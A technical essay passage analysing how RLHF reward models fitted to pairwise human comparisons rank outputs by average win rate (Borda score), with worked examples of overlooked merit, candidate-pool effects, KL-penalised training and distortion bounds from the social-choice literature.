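In Thurstone's first example, B has 1.5 times the spread of A, and C has 1.5 times the spread of B. B's average exceeds A's by the spread of A, and C's average exceeds B's by the spread of B. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the second difference in averages is 1.5 times as large as the first. In another example, B and C are equally good on average and better than A, but C is much harder to judge. B might beat A 90% of the time and C might beat A only 75% of the time. The Bradley–Terry conversion would then give B a lead of 2.20 over A and C a lead of 1.10, so B would get twice the credit for the same difference in quality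 because it is easier to judge.

Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, assumes that all spreads are equal. The square root is then the same for every pair, so the win rate alone determines the difference. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model makes the same simplification, with a logistic curve in place of the bell curve. Thurstone considered equal spread acceptable for "rough measurement" and listed a scale for English composition among the possible uses. But elsewhere he thought compositions were hardly likely to be uniform enough in ambiguity, and he wanted experimenters to test the assumption in each case. The outputs of a language model vary at least as much as the school compositions he had in mind.

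The assumption fails badly when evaluators notice excellence only some of the time. Impressions of the competent output have zero spread. With $p = 0.4$, impressions of the excellent output average 1.2, with a spread of 1.47.

Allowing for unequal spreads doesn't fix the problem. A 40% win rate corresponds to $z = -0.25$, and multiplying by 1.47 puts the excellent output 0.37 *below* the competent one, although its average impression is 0.2 above and its true worth is 2 above. The sign stays wrong because Thurstone's formula is based on bell curves. These are symmetric, so the specimen with the higher average wins more than half the time, whatever the spreads. Impressions of the excellent output form two clumps, the larger one at the bottom. Such lopsided impressions can reverse the direction of a gap, whereas unequal spread alone distorts only its size. Thurstone thought a bell curve was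 a safe assumption for a group of judges unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. Knowing or not knowing the lemma splits evaluators in much this way.

### One comparison per pair

Measuring spreads takes repeated judgments of the same specimens. Thurstone worked out that, even with simplifying assumptions, an experimenter needs at least four specimens and a win rate for each of the six pairs. Thurstone's later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, gave a criterion for deciding from the data whether the experimenter can assume equal spreads.

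Preference data for language models rarely allow such a test. In their training data, Khorasani and colleagues found only one distinct pair of outputs for 6,764 of 6,765 prompts from HelpSteer2 and for 22,112 of 22,756 from HelpSteer3. A typical output appears in a single comparison, so there are about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ outputs. Sun and colleagues note that the number of comparisons needed to estimate $N$ separate scores grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. They contrast this with the Arena leaderboard, which had over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. Win rates can be measured directly from that many comparisons, but with only one per output, they have to be inferred using a reward model.

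It does so by pooling similar pairs. Suppose each of a thousand prompts has one comparison between a clean answer and an answer with a typo, and the clean answer wins 990 times. The reward model can learn that a typo lowers the score by 4.6 points, although nobody judged the same pair twice. This works well for typos, which are common and look alike.

The six-line proof is harder to pool correctly. The outputs that most resemble it are short proofs that seem to skip a step, and most of them do. Suppose a fifth of these are excellent, with $p = 0.4$, and the rest are flawed. The whole group then wins 8% of the time against textbook proofs. A reward model that cannot tell the excellent ones from the flawed ones would score them all 2.44 points below the textbook proof, although the excellent ones' own win rate would put them only 0.41 below. A more capable reward model could learn the distinction,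 because doing so would help it predict evaluators' choices. But predicting those choices could at best reduce the deficit to 0.41 points, which would still wrongly rank the excellent proofs below the textbook proof.

Pooling also has to keep the gaps between scores finite. As Kaufmann and colleagues explain, a comparison that occurs once shows which output won but not how often it would win, so raising the winner's score further always reduces the loss on that comparison. In principle, the gap could grow without limit. In practice, it doesn't, mainly because the network tends to treat similar outputs alike, so the learned distances partly reflect which outputs the network finds similar. Distances between different kinds of output are even less reliable. If the data compare poems only with poems and code only with code, no comparison determines how a one-point gap between poems relates to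 a one-point gap between programs.

### Majority votes

Some developers collect several judgments of the same pair but keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects do this and treat the other judgments as noise. A 55% preference and a 99% preference can then produce the same record.

How much this changes depends on the size of the panel. If 55% of evaluators prefer output $A$, a single evaluator picks it 55% of the time. A panel of five picks it by majority vote 59% of the time, a panel of 101 does so 84% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 does so 99.9% of the time. Over many similar pairs, the fitted gap grows from 0.20 points with one evaluator to 0.38 with five and 1.69 with 101. A reward model that pools single judgments at least preserves the 55%, whereas majority labels from a large panel turn it into near certainty.

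Voting can help a subtle merit. The better database query wins 60% of single judgments, and with a large enough panel it would win as reliably as the corrected typo, so the elevenfold difference between their gaps would disappear. But the six-line proof, which wins 40% of single judgments, would almost certainly lose before the same panel. A small change in recognition, from $p = 0.49$ to $p = 0.51$, would reverse the label, while changes that stayed on one side of one half would have no effect.

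When developers apply majority voting to every pair, the reward model ranks outputs by how many pairwise contests they win, a method voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, present it as an advantage because an output that beats every other output by majority is sure to get the highest score. This property, Condorcet consistency, is a common test of whether a voting method respects the majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Xiao and colleagues, that RLHF has the property when a single evaluator labels each comparison. The majority in that case may be one person.

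Condorcet consistency is attractive when evaluators can see everything that matters, but in the running example it guarantees the wrong result for any $p$ below one half. The competent output wins both its contests, the excellent one wins one, and the flawed one wins none. If developers keep the individual judgments, the size of each win counts again, because an output's rank then depends on its average win rate against the candidate pool.

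## Why the fitted score follows average wins against the candidate pool

The candidate pool is the set of outputs from which developers draw the pairs they show to evaluators. An output's average win rate against that pool is called its Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who championed a similar voting rule in the eighteenth century. Under Borda's rule, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Its total across all voters is the number of one-on-one contests it would win if every voter judged every pair, and dividing that total by the number of contests it would enter gives its average win rate.

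If a reward model can give every output its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks outputs in the order of their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the results they were fitting followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the choices of evaluators who overlook excellence don't. The ranking result holds whatever the win rates are. A 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues comes closest to this general result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF.

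### Matching predicted wins to observed wins

Take one prompt, and let $D$ give the probability of drawing each output from the pool. With unlimited comparisons, the logistic loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big].$$

Consider a single pair in which $y$ wins a fraction $P$ of the comparisons and the reward model puts it $g$ points ahead. The loss on that pair is $-P\log\sigma(g)-(1-P)\log(1-\sigma(g))$, and its slope as $g$ grows is simply $\sigma(g)-P$, the predicted win rate minus the actual one. Raising the score of $y$ widens its gap over every opponent at once, so the slopes average over the pool:

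$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)}=D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)-P(y\succ z)\big].$$

At the best fit $r^*$, this slope is zero for every output, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]=\mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

So the fit gets each output's average win rate right, even where it gets the individual win rates wrong.

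Let $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r^*(z))]$ be the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for an output with score $t$. All outputs face the same pool, so $f$ is the same function for all of them, and it always rises with $t$. Since $\mathrm{Borda}(y)=f(r^*(y))$, Borda scores and fitted scores rank outputs in the same order.

In the running example, the pool contains one flawed, one competent and one excellent output, and the recognition probability is 0.4. The competent output always beats the flawed one and beats the excellent one 60% of the time. The excellent output beats the flawed one 70% of the time, because 40% of evaluators notice its merit and the other 60% see both outputs as flawed and pick at random. Matching each output's average win rate gives fitted scores of about 2.22 for the competent output, 1.38 for the excellent one and 0 for the flawed one.

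| Pair | Actual win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competent beats flawed | 100% | 90% |
| Competent beats excellent | 60% | 70% |
| Excellent beats flawed | 70% | 80% |

Every fitted win rate is off by about ten points, but the averages are the same in both columns, at 80% for the competent output and 55% for the excellent one. No finite scores could match all three pairs, because a 100% win rate requires an infinite gap. Fitting the competent output's perfect record against the flawed one roughly doubles the competent output's lead over the excellent one, from the 0.41 points supported by their direct comparisons to 0.84.

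### What the proof requires

The argument holds when comparisons are unlimited, pairs are drawn at random from one pool, each output has its own score, and the best-fitting scores are finite. An output that never lost would have no finite best score, because raising its score would always improve the fit. In the running example the scores stay finite because each kind of output sometimes loses to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle the infinite case by adding a small penalty on large scores, and prove that the fitted scores still rank outputs in the same order as the Borda scores when all pairs are equally likely.

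Random pairing matters more. If excellent outputs were mostly compared with competent ones, and competent outputs with flawed ones, the fit would still match each output's average win rate against its own opponents. But $f$ would differ from output to output, so a higher average would no longer guarantee a higher score. Similarly, when schedules are uneven, a sports rating can place a team that wins 60% of its games against strong opponents above one that wins 70% against weak ones.

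Real reward models violate the condition about separate scores. They compute each output's score from a list of numbers called an embedding, so outputs with the same embedding get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* splits the resulting excess loss into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different outputs as if they were the same, such as the six-line proof and a flawed one. The agreement cost comes from win rates that no single scale can fit, as in the table above. A richer embedding reduces the embedding loss but tends to raise the agreement cost, because it exposes more inconsistent comparisons. In experiments on synthetic data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

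*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that when rewards are restricted to weighted sums of fixed features, standard losses sometimes give the lower score to an option that every voter prefers. An unrestricted fit could never do this, because an option that everyone ranks above another also wins at least as often against each third option. The restricted fit can fail even when suitable weights exist. In the counterexample as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it, some choice of weights would reproduce the majority's whole ranking, but the fit doesn't select it. Halpern and colleagues explain that all the score gaps depend on the same weights, so the fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong to do better on features that matter in many others. They also say that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice. The Borda order is therefore best understood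 as the target of training with ample data and a flexible reward model, and actual scores can depart from it.

### Winning the comparison and losing the ranking

Suppose now that 55% of evaluators notice the excellent output's merit. It wins most of its comparisons with the competent output, so the premise that $p$ is below one half no longer holds. But against the flawed output it wins only 77.5% of the time, since the 45% who miss its merit pick at random. With one output of each kind in the pool, its average over its two opponents is

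$$\frac{0.55+0.775}{2}=0.6625,$$

while the competent output's average is

$$\frac{0.45+1}{2}=0.725.$$

The competent output scores 0.21 points higher than the excellent one. The fitted reward model therefore predicts that the competent output wins 55% of their comparisons, but it actually wins 45%.

The number of flawed outputs determines how far this can go. Let the pool contain one excellent output, one competent output and $k$ flawed ones. The excellent output's expected wins, one comparison per opponent, add up to $p+k(1+p)/2$, and the competent output's to $(1-p)+k$. These are equal when

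$$p=\frac{k+2}{k+4}.$$

With no flawed outputs in the pool, the break-even recognition probability is 0.5, as in a direct comparison. It rises to 0.6 with one flawed output and 0.8 with six, and approaches 1 as the number of flawed outputs $k$ grows. In a pool where almost every output is flawed, an output that nine in ten evaluators recognize as excellent can therefore rank below a competent one. A weak model on a hard task may produce such a pool.

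The break-even value of $p$ depends only on the share of flawed outputs in the pool. Each extra competent or excellent opponent adds $p-\tfrac12$ to the excellent output's lead over the competent one in total wins, while each extra flawed opponent subtracts $(1-p)/2$. If flawed outputs make up a fraction $f$ of the pool, the break-even value is $1/(2-f)$.

Near-copies count toward that share. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that adding near-duplicates of an existing option can substantially change the scores from a standard fit. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that their number reflects how developers sampled and filtered outputs as much as what people prefer. If a model words one mistaken proof in ten ways, the break-even rises from 0.6 to 0.86 without any new information about the excellent proof.

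Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced such a reversal in a trained language model. They simulated a population choosing a favorite color. Two people in five ranked red first, green second and blue last, and three in five ranked blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats either rival by three votes to two. But red beats green unanimously, so it wins 7 of its 10 individual contests against blue's 6. The researchers drew 2,048 comparisons from this population, fitted a reward model and trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with PPO. It answered red almost every time. When they removed green, which loses to red unanimously and to blue by majority, the model trained on the remaining two colors answered blue almost every time. (A method that trains on pairwise preferences without compressing them into one score chose blue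 in both cases.)

The experiment used one prompt, three possible answers and no KL penalty, so it provides little evidence of how often such reversals occur in ordinary training. But the pool effect still occurred with a finite data set, a neural reward model and actual policy optimization.

A stronger pool can help the excellent output overtake the competent one. Suppose a good output, worth 2 and always recognized as such, replaces the flawed one, and $p$ is again 0.4. The excellent output beats each of the others only when evaluators notice its merit, so its average win rate is 0.4. The competent output beats the excellent one 60% of the time but never beats the good one, so its average is 0.3. The excellent output now ranks above the competent one, even though it loses most of their direct comparisons. But the good output ranks above both, with an average of 0.8, so training would still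 favor an output whose merit evaluators always notice over one that is worth more.

### How policy optimization magnifies the gap

In the pool with one output of each kind and $p=0.4$, the competent output scores 0.84 points higher than the excellent one. Suppose the starting model writes each kind a third of the time and training reaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective.

| | Flawed | Competent | Excellent | Average worth |
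|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 |
| $\beta=1$ | 7% | 65% | 28% | 1.49 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 1% | 83% | 16% | 1.30 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1.00 |

Light optimization helps because most of the outputs it removes are flawed. The average worth peaks at about 1.51, near $\beta=1.4$. At lower $\beta$, few flawed outputs remain, and further training mostly replaces excellent outputs with competent ones. At $\beta=0.1$, the average worth is lower than before training, although the score has risen throughout.

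The candidate pool strongly affects the result. With only competent and excellent outputs in the data, training at $\beta=0.1$ left the excellent output with a share of 1.7%. Adding flawed outputs reduced this to 0.02%, even though evaluators judged the excellent output against the competent one exactly as before. The same ordering applies to DPO when the language model can represent the exact solution. Halpern and colleagues note that this solution multiplies one output's probability by a larger factor than another's exactly when the first output has the higher Borda score.

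If developers collect fresh comparisons from the trained model, the pool changes. As flawed outputs disappear, the break-even value of $p$ falls toward one half. The competent output's lead over an output with $p=0.4$ shrinks from 0.84 points to 0.41 but never disappears. An output with $p=0.55$ can recover. After one round at $\beta=0.1$, its share has fallen from 33% to 11%, but the flawed outputs are almost gone, so it leads the competent output by 0.20 points in the next round. If each round measures drift from the latest model, its share rises to 48% in the second round and 87% in the third.

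Such a recovery requires that the excellent output still appear often enough after the first round to be compared. At $\beta=0.02$, the first round would cut its share to about one in 35,000, so later comparisons would almost never include it. If developers reuse the original data instead, the flawed outputs remain in the pool and the competent output stays ahead.

### Percentiles in place of amounts

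Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that explains what average wins measure. Let $z$ again be the hidden context, such as whether an evaluator noticed the merit, and let $u(y,z)$ be how good output $y$ seems in that context. Then

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z\big(u(y,z)\big)\big],$$

where $F_z$ is the cumulative distribution function of the pool in context $z$, the fraction of the pool that looks worse than a given value, with ties counting half. In other words, each evaluator gives an output a percentile rank within the pool, and the Borda score averages those ranks. Expected utility averages the values themselves.

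In the pool with one of each kind, an evaluator who notices the merit sees outputs worth 0, 1 and 3. The excellent output's percentile is 83, counting its tie with itself, and the competent one's is 50. An evaluator who misses the merit sees 0, 1 and 0, which puts the competent output at 83 and the excellent one at 33. With $p=0.4$, the averages are 53 for the excellent output and 70 for the competent one. If the excellent output were worth 300, its percentile among evaluators who notice the merit would still be 83.

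In a large pool with a bell-shaped distribution of values, an output's percentile rises quickly with quality near the average and slowly at the extremes. Going from average to one standard deviation above it moves an output from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but going up two more moves it only to the 99.9th. Suppose an output looks three standard deviations above average to half the evaluators and one below average to the rest. Its average perceived quality is one standard deviation above the pool's, but its average percentile is only about 58, the same as that of an output that always looks 0.2 standard deviations above average. Very bad outcomes lose weight in the same way.

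Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with a pool of options numbered from 0 to 1. An option $a$ below 0.8 is always worth $a$. An option at or above 0.8 is worth either $2a$ or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip that is the same for every option in a comparison. Every option is therefore worth $a$ on average, and option 1 has the highest average. Standard preference learning produced scores that closely tracked the Borda scores and diverged from the averages.

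A short calculation shows by how much. Option 1 wins half its comparisons with any safe option, even one worth 0.01, because it is worth nothing half the time. Safe options are 80% of the pool. Against the other risky options, it wins when the coin lands well and ties when it lands badly, for an average of 75%. Its Borda score is

$$0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.75=0.55.$$

A safe option $a$ beats the safe options below it, which make up a fraction $a$ of the pool, loses to the safe options above it, and wins half its comparisons with the risky fifth, so its Borda score is $a+0.1$. Option 1 has the highest average worth, 1.0, but its score only equals that of a safe option worth 0.45. The top scores, close to 0.9, go to safe options just below 0.8, so a policy that maximized the learned score would give up about a fifth of the available average worth. If the coin represented evaluators overlooking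 quality that is always present, option 1 would really be worth 2, and the policy would give up three fifths of the available worth.

### When the order of averages survives

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted score preserves the order of average utilities when deviations from those averages are independent and have the same distribution for every output. The Borda score explains why. Suppose $A$ has a higher average than $B$. Against any third output, $A$ wins at least as often as $B$ does, because its impressions have the same distribution as $B$'s, shifted upward. $A$ also beats $B$ more than half the time, provided that near-ties in the deviations are possible, so that even a small lead affects some choices. $A$ therefore has the higher Borda score. Since this reasoning applies to each opponent separately, adding weak or strong outputs to the pool cannot reverse the order.

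In the running example, the shapes differ, so the result depends on which opponents are present.

It would be natural to hope that training at least gets the order right whenever the majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a counterexample. Option $a$ is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest. Option $b$ is worth 3 to 90%, including everyone who likes $a$, and 1 to the other 10%. Option $c$ is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority agrees with them in every pair: $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ with 60% each, and $b$ beats $c$ with 90%. But $b$ averages 65% against its two opponents and $a$ only 60%, so training puts $b$ first. A developer who checked the majority in every pair would find no mistake in the data and would still get the wrong ranking. (Their further result, that no method can always recover the order of averages from comparisons alone, applies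 even with just two options.)

### Blandness and compromise

Critics of Borda's rule have long objected that it favors bland candidates. In the classic version of this objection, which Halpern and colleagues attribute to Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, moderate approval from everyone can beat strong approval from many people when the others strongly object. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) applies the criticism to language models and suggests that some may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the preference loss, not only because of deliberate safety training. Both causes would produce similar blandness, so we can't tell which one was responsible just by observing it in a finished model.

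An and Du also draw on *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) to caution against applying results from voting theory directly to RLHF. An election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a huge range of related outputs and changes as developers collect more data. This matters for the charge of blandness because the candidate pool could become more or less favorable to distinctive outputs during training.

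Average wins don't always favor the steady option either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a model has three strategies for answering queries and learns the one with the most Borda points. Strategy A gets 4 points, B gets 2 and C gets 3. C is never the best on any query, so with three queries it must come second on each, while A comes first on two and last on one. But C has the highest total utility. It might be worth 9 on every query, while A is worth 10, 10 and 0. The model still learns A, because A's two narrow wins earn as many points as large ones would.

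The case for compromise is that a widely acceptable output protects people from one that a minority loves and others find harmful. We can measure that protection in the running example. Suppose those who don't appreciate the excellent output find it harmful and rank it below the flawed one instead of level with it. With $p=0.4$ and one output of each kind in the pool, the excellent output's average win rate falls from 55% to 40%. Average wins therefore distinguish an output that people dislike from one whose value they miss, but a direct comparison with the competent output could not.

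But the protection depends on how many people object, not on how badly the output harms them. The break-even share of admirers becomes $(k+1)/(k+2)$, which for one flawed output is two thirds instead of 60%. An output that 70% of people love still ranks first even if it seriously harms the other 30%.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that this limit matters. They trained reward models on conversations in which some labels recorded the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, then tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The researchers attribute this to the Borda rule, under which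 a response that is very helpful for a harmful purpose can win enough helpfulness comparisons to offset its losses on harmlessness.

Compromise is easiest to defend when people want different things and have similar stakes, as with the recipes in grams or cups. That defense is weak for the six-line proof, because the proof is correct and choosing the textbook argument spares the evaluators who missed the lemma little more than the effort of following the proof. A developer who sees only the comparisons can't tell whether an output lost because people found it harmful or because they didn't understand it, unless the pool also contains outputs that those evaluators would rank between the two being compared.

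## What no number of comparisons can reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons can always find the output that does the most good on average, however much data it has. The limit therefore applies beyond the particular way of fitting comparisons that produces the Borda order.

Two groups of readers show why. In both groups, everyone values a flawed poem at 0 and a competent poem at 1. A difficult poem appeals to 40% of readers in each group and does nothing for the rest. The groups differ only in how much the difficult poem's admirers value it.

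| | Value to admirers | Average value | Wins against the competent poem | Wins against the flawed poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 3 | 1.2 | 40% | 70% |
| Second group | 2 | 0.8 | 40% | 70% |

The difficult poem is the best of the three for the first group, and the competent poem is the best for the second. But both groups produce the same comparisons, however many the developer collects. Any method that computes scores from those comparisons gives both groups the same ranking, which is wrong for one of them. Picking a ranking at random would still be wrong at least half the time for one group.

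The original proof needs only two options. The first is always worth 0. The second is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 in population A, and equally likely to be worth 1 or −3 in population B. It wins half its comparisons in both populations, but its average value is 1 in A and −1 in B.

Asking each reader more questions doesn't distinguish the two groups of poetry readers, because admirers in both rank the three poems in the same order. Adding a fourth poem for reference doesn't help either, unless the developer already knows how much readers value it. If everyone in the first group values the new poem at 2.5 and everyone in the second at 1.5, the rankings still match.

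The problem is worse when evaluators can be mistaken. Suppose 40% of evaluators see why the six-line proof is correct and the rest think it has a gap. Another short proof does have a gap, which 60% of evaluators spot and 40% miss. Both proofs win 40% of their comparisons with the textbook argument, but the first is worth 3 and the second is worth 0. A developer therefore can't fix the original problem by raising the score of everything a minority prefers, since this would also reward subtle mistakes.

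Siththaranjan and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that every data set is this ambiguous, and outside information can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. For example, a developer who knew that nobody valued the difficult poem above 2 could safely choose the competent one, because the difficult poem would then average at most 0.8.

### One evaluator and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons can fail to identify the best model even if a single evaluator makes all of them and notices every merit. This is because comparisons don't show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

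Their proof uses two models whose answers differ on only two prompts. Suppose one asks for a proof and the other for an email. Model A writes the excellent proof and a flawed email, while model B writes the competent proof and a competent email. Two people rank the answers to each prompt identically, but the second has less use for proofs and values each one a quarter as much as the first does.

| | Proof | Email | Total |
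|---|---|---|---|
| First person, model A | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First person, model B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second person, model A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second person, model B | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

The first person is better off with model A and the second with model B. But both prefer A's proof and B's email, so they give the developer identical data. Either model the training method selects will be the wrong one for one of them.

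Whitfill and Slocum assume that preferences over whole models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Under these conditions, a model's value is the sum, over prompts, of the expected value of its answers. These values share a unit, so changing the unit for one prompt means changing it for all the others. Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't determine the unit for that prompt. Even choices between gambles on those answers wouldn't determine it, although they would distinguish the two groups of poetry readers. The evaluator would have to choose between improvements on different prompts, such as getting the better proof or getting the better email.

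The theorem matters only when no available model is best on every prompt. If the developer could train a model that wrote both the excellent proof and the competent email, the rankings within prompts would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum count a model as available if the network can represent it and it is close enough to the starting model. They report signs of trade-offs between prompts in a DPO run, where the loss rose on 27 of the 100 held-out examples they tracked.

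A limit on KL divergence can force a trade-off between prompts even when the network is perfectly flexible. Suppose the starting model gives the better answer half the time on each of two prompts, and the developer allows a total divergence of 0.69. The trained model can then always give the better answer to one prompt, or split the divergence evenly and give it 89% of the time on both. When one prompt matters twice as much as the other, the even split loses only about 3% of the achievable gain. When it matters 500 times as much, the even split loses about 22%. A developer who doesn't know the stakes therefore loses little by splitting evenly if they are similar, but much more if one of the prompts concerns, say, a dangerous drug dose.

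### What inconsistent choices reveal

Both proofs assume that evaluators always choose the output they value more. Real evaluators are less consistent, and their inconsistency is informative if they waver more when two outputs are close in value. Suppose each extra unit of value raised the chance of choosing an output by exactly 10 percentage points. The difficult poem would then win 52% of its comparisons with the competent one in the first group of readers and 48% in the second, so the majority would be right in both groups.

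Halpern and colleagues explain that win rates determine average values in general only if the relation between value and choice is linear. With any other relation, including the logistic curve, two populations can have the same win rates but different average values, even with one prompt and two outputs.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much value this can cost. In their model, each user values every output somewhere between 0 and 1, and prefers output $x$ to output $y$ with probability

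$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big).$$

Here $\beta$ measures how consistently users choose. It is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty, which is also often written $\beta$. At $\beta=5$, a user who values one output at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

On this scale, the difficult poem is worth 1 to the 40% of the first group who like it and 0 to the others, and the competent poem is worth a third to everyone. Less consistent readers produce a better result:

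| Consistency | Admirers choosing the difficult poem | Others choosing it | Its overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 79% | 34% | 52% |
| $\beta=5$ | 97% | 16% | 48% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 40% |

The difficult poem has the higher average value, and at $\beta=2$ it also wins most of its comparisons. Its admirers feel more strongly than the other readers, so the poem gains more votes from inconsistency than it loses. But inconsistency also weakens the signal, so it takes more comparisons to detect.

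### How much value can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best result, while one with a distortion of 3 achieves, in the worst case, a third of the best possible average utility. The concept comes from voting theory, and they apply it assuming unlimited comparisons, so any loss comes from the kind of data rather than a shortage of it.

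The lower bound rests on a population in which every comparison splits 50–50. With $\beta=5$ and a large number of outputs, about 20% of users value one special output at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value the special output at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. When users compare the special output with any other, the minority picks it 99.3% of the time and the majority 37.8%, so it wins exactly 50% of comparisons overall. Comparisons between two ordinary outputs also split evenly, because each user values them equally.

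The special output has an average value of 0.20, and each of the others has an average value of 0.08. But every win rate is one half, so the data don't show which output is special. A method can only guess, and with many outputs it will almost always pick one of the others, whose average value is lower by a factor of about 2.5.

The loss comes from the bend in the logistic curve. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the win rate only four times as far from one half. Four mildly opposed users can therefore cancel out one who cares ten times as much. As the majority's preference becomes weaker and the number of outputs grows, the ratio approaches

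$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below 1.08 at $\beta=1$, about 2.5 at $\beta=5$, or 5.0 at $\beta=10$. This bound grows without limit as users approach perfect consistency, the case Siththaranjan and colleagues consider.

Unlike the rankings of the poetry readers, these choices become more informative when the same person answers twice. Suppose each user compares the special output with two others, and the two choices are independent given that user's tastes. The special output wins both times for 31% of users, while an ordinary output does so for 25%, so the two can be told apart. Halpern and colleagues describe models with more structure in which two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Ordinary training doesn't use this information.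 Gölz and colleagues show that however many comparisons each user gives, their bound still applies to RLHF and any other method that rarely selects an output that loses to every other by majority.

### Guarantees for RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the lower bound, so no other method can offer a better guarantee from one comparison per user. Their proof uses the fact that, at $\beta=5$, an output that wins at least half its comparisons with another has at least 39% of the other's average value. The same holds for models that mix several outputs, including the best model available.

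RLHF without a KL constraint has a weaker guarantee because it selects the output with the highest average win rate against the candidate pool. The proof has to relate that output to the pool, and then the pool to the best output, so the factor of 2.5 applies twice. At $\beta=5$, this limits RLHF's distortion to at most 6.4. Gölz and colleagues also construct cases in which it reaches 3.5, so the true worst case lies between 3.5 and 6.4. For large $\beta$, the lower bound grows in proportion to $\beta$ and the upper bound in proportion to $\beta^2$. The same bounds apply to Arena's leaderboard, which uses the same kind of fit, so the top model could be several times less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

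Gölz and colleagues consider the guarantee for Nash learning quite reasonable. If a user picks the worst possible output over the best one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34.

But that calculation depends on nobody having much more at stake than anyone else. Suppose one reader gains 300 from a poem, while a typical reader can gain 1 and picks the better poem 88% of the time. To fit both on a scale from 0 to 1, we must divide every value by 300, and $\beta$ must then be about 600 to keep the typical reader's choices the same. The guarantee then weakens to a factor of 300. The scale also needs a meaningful zero, since a ratio of average values makes little sense when some outputs do harm.

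The guarantee also doesn't cover merit that evaluators overlook. If the special output were worth 1 to everyone but 80% of users failed to notice its merit, the loss would be at least tenfold instead of 2.5-fold. Gölz and colleagues' bounds limit the loss from differing tastes, but no similar bound is possible for overlooked merit, because it could be arbitrarily large without changing anyone's choice.

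### When the model must stay near its starting point

With a KL constraint, it is fair to compare each method's result with the best model that satisfies the same constraint. By that comparison, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$.

The construction uses popular, mild and niche outputs. Almost everyone values the popular outputs at 1, the mild output at $1/\beta$ and the niche output at 0. A small minority values only the niche output, at 1. Popular outputs make up nearly the whole candidate pool, but the starting model almost never produces them, and the KL constraint is tight enough to keep them rare. The choice is therefore effectively between the mild output and the niche one. The starting model produces each about half the time.

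At $\beta=5$, the minority is 6.3% of users. The mild output has an average value of 0.19, three times the niche output's 0.06, and wins 69% of their direct comparisons. But nearly all the data in this pool compare one of the two with a popular output. Most users choose the popular output in either case, so their preference for the mild output hardly shows, while the minority reliably picks the niche output. The niche output therefore wins 6.9% of its comparisons with popular outputs, and the mild output wins 4.8%. RLHF gives the niche output the higher score and trains the model to write it almost every time.

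At $\beta=10$, the minority shrinks to about one user in 2,200, and RLHF still selects the niche output even though the mild one is 220 times as valuable on average.

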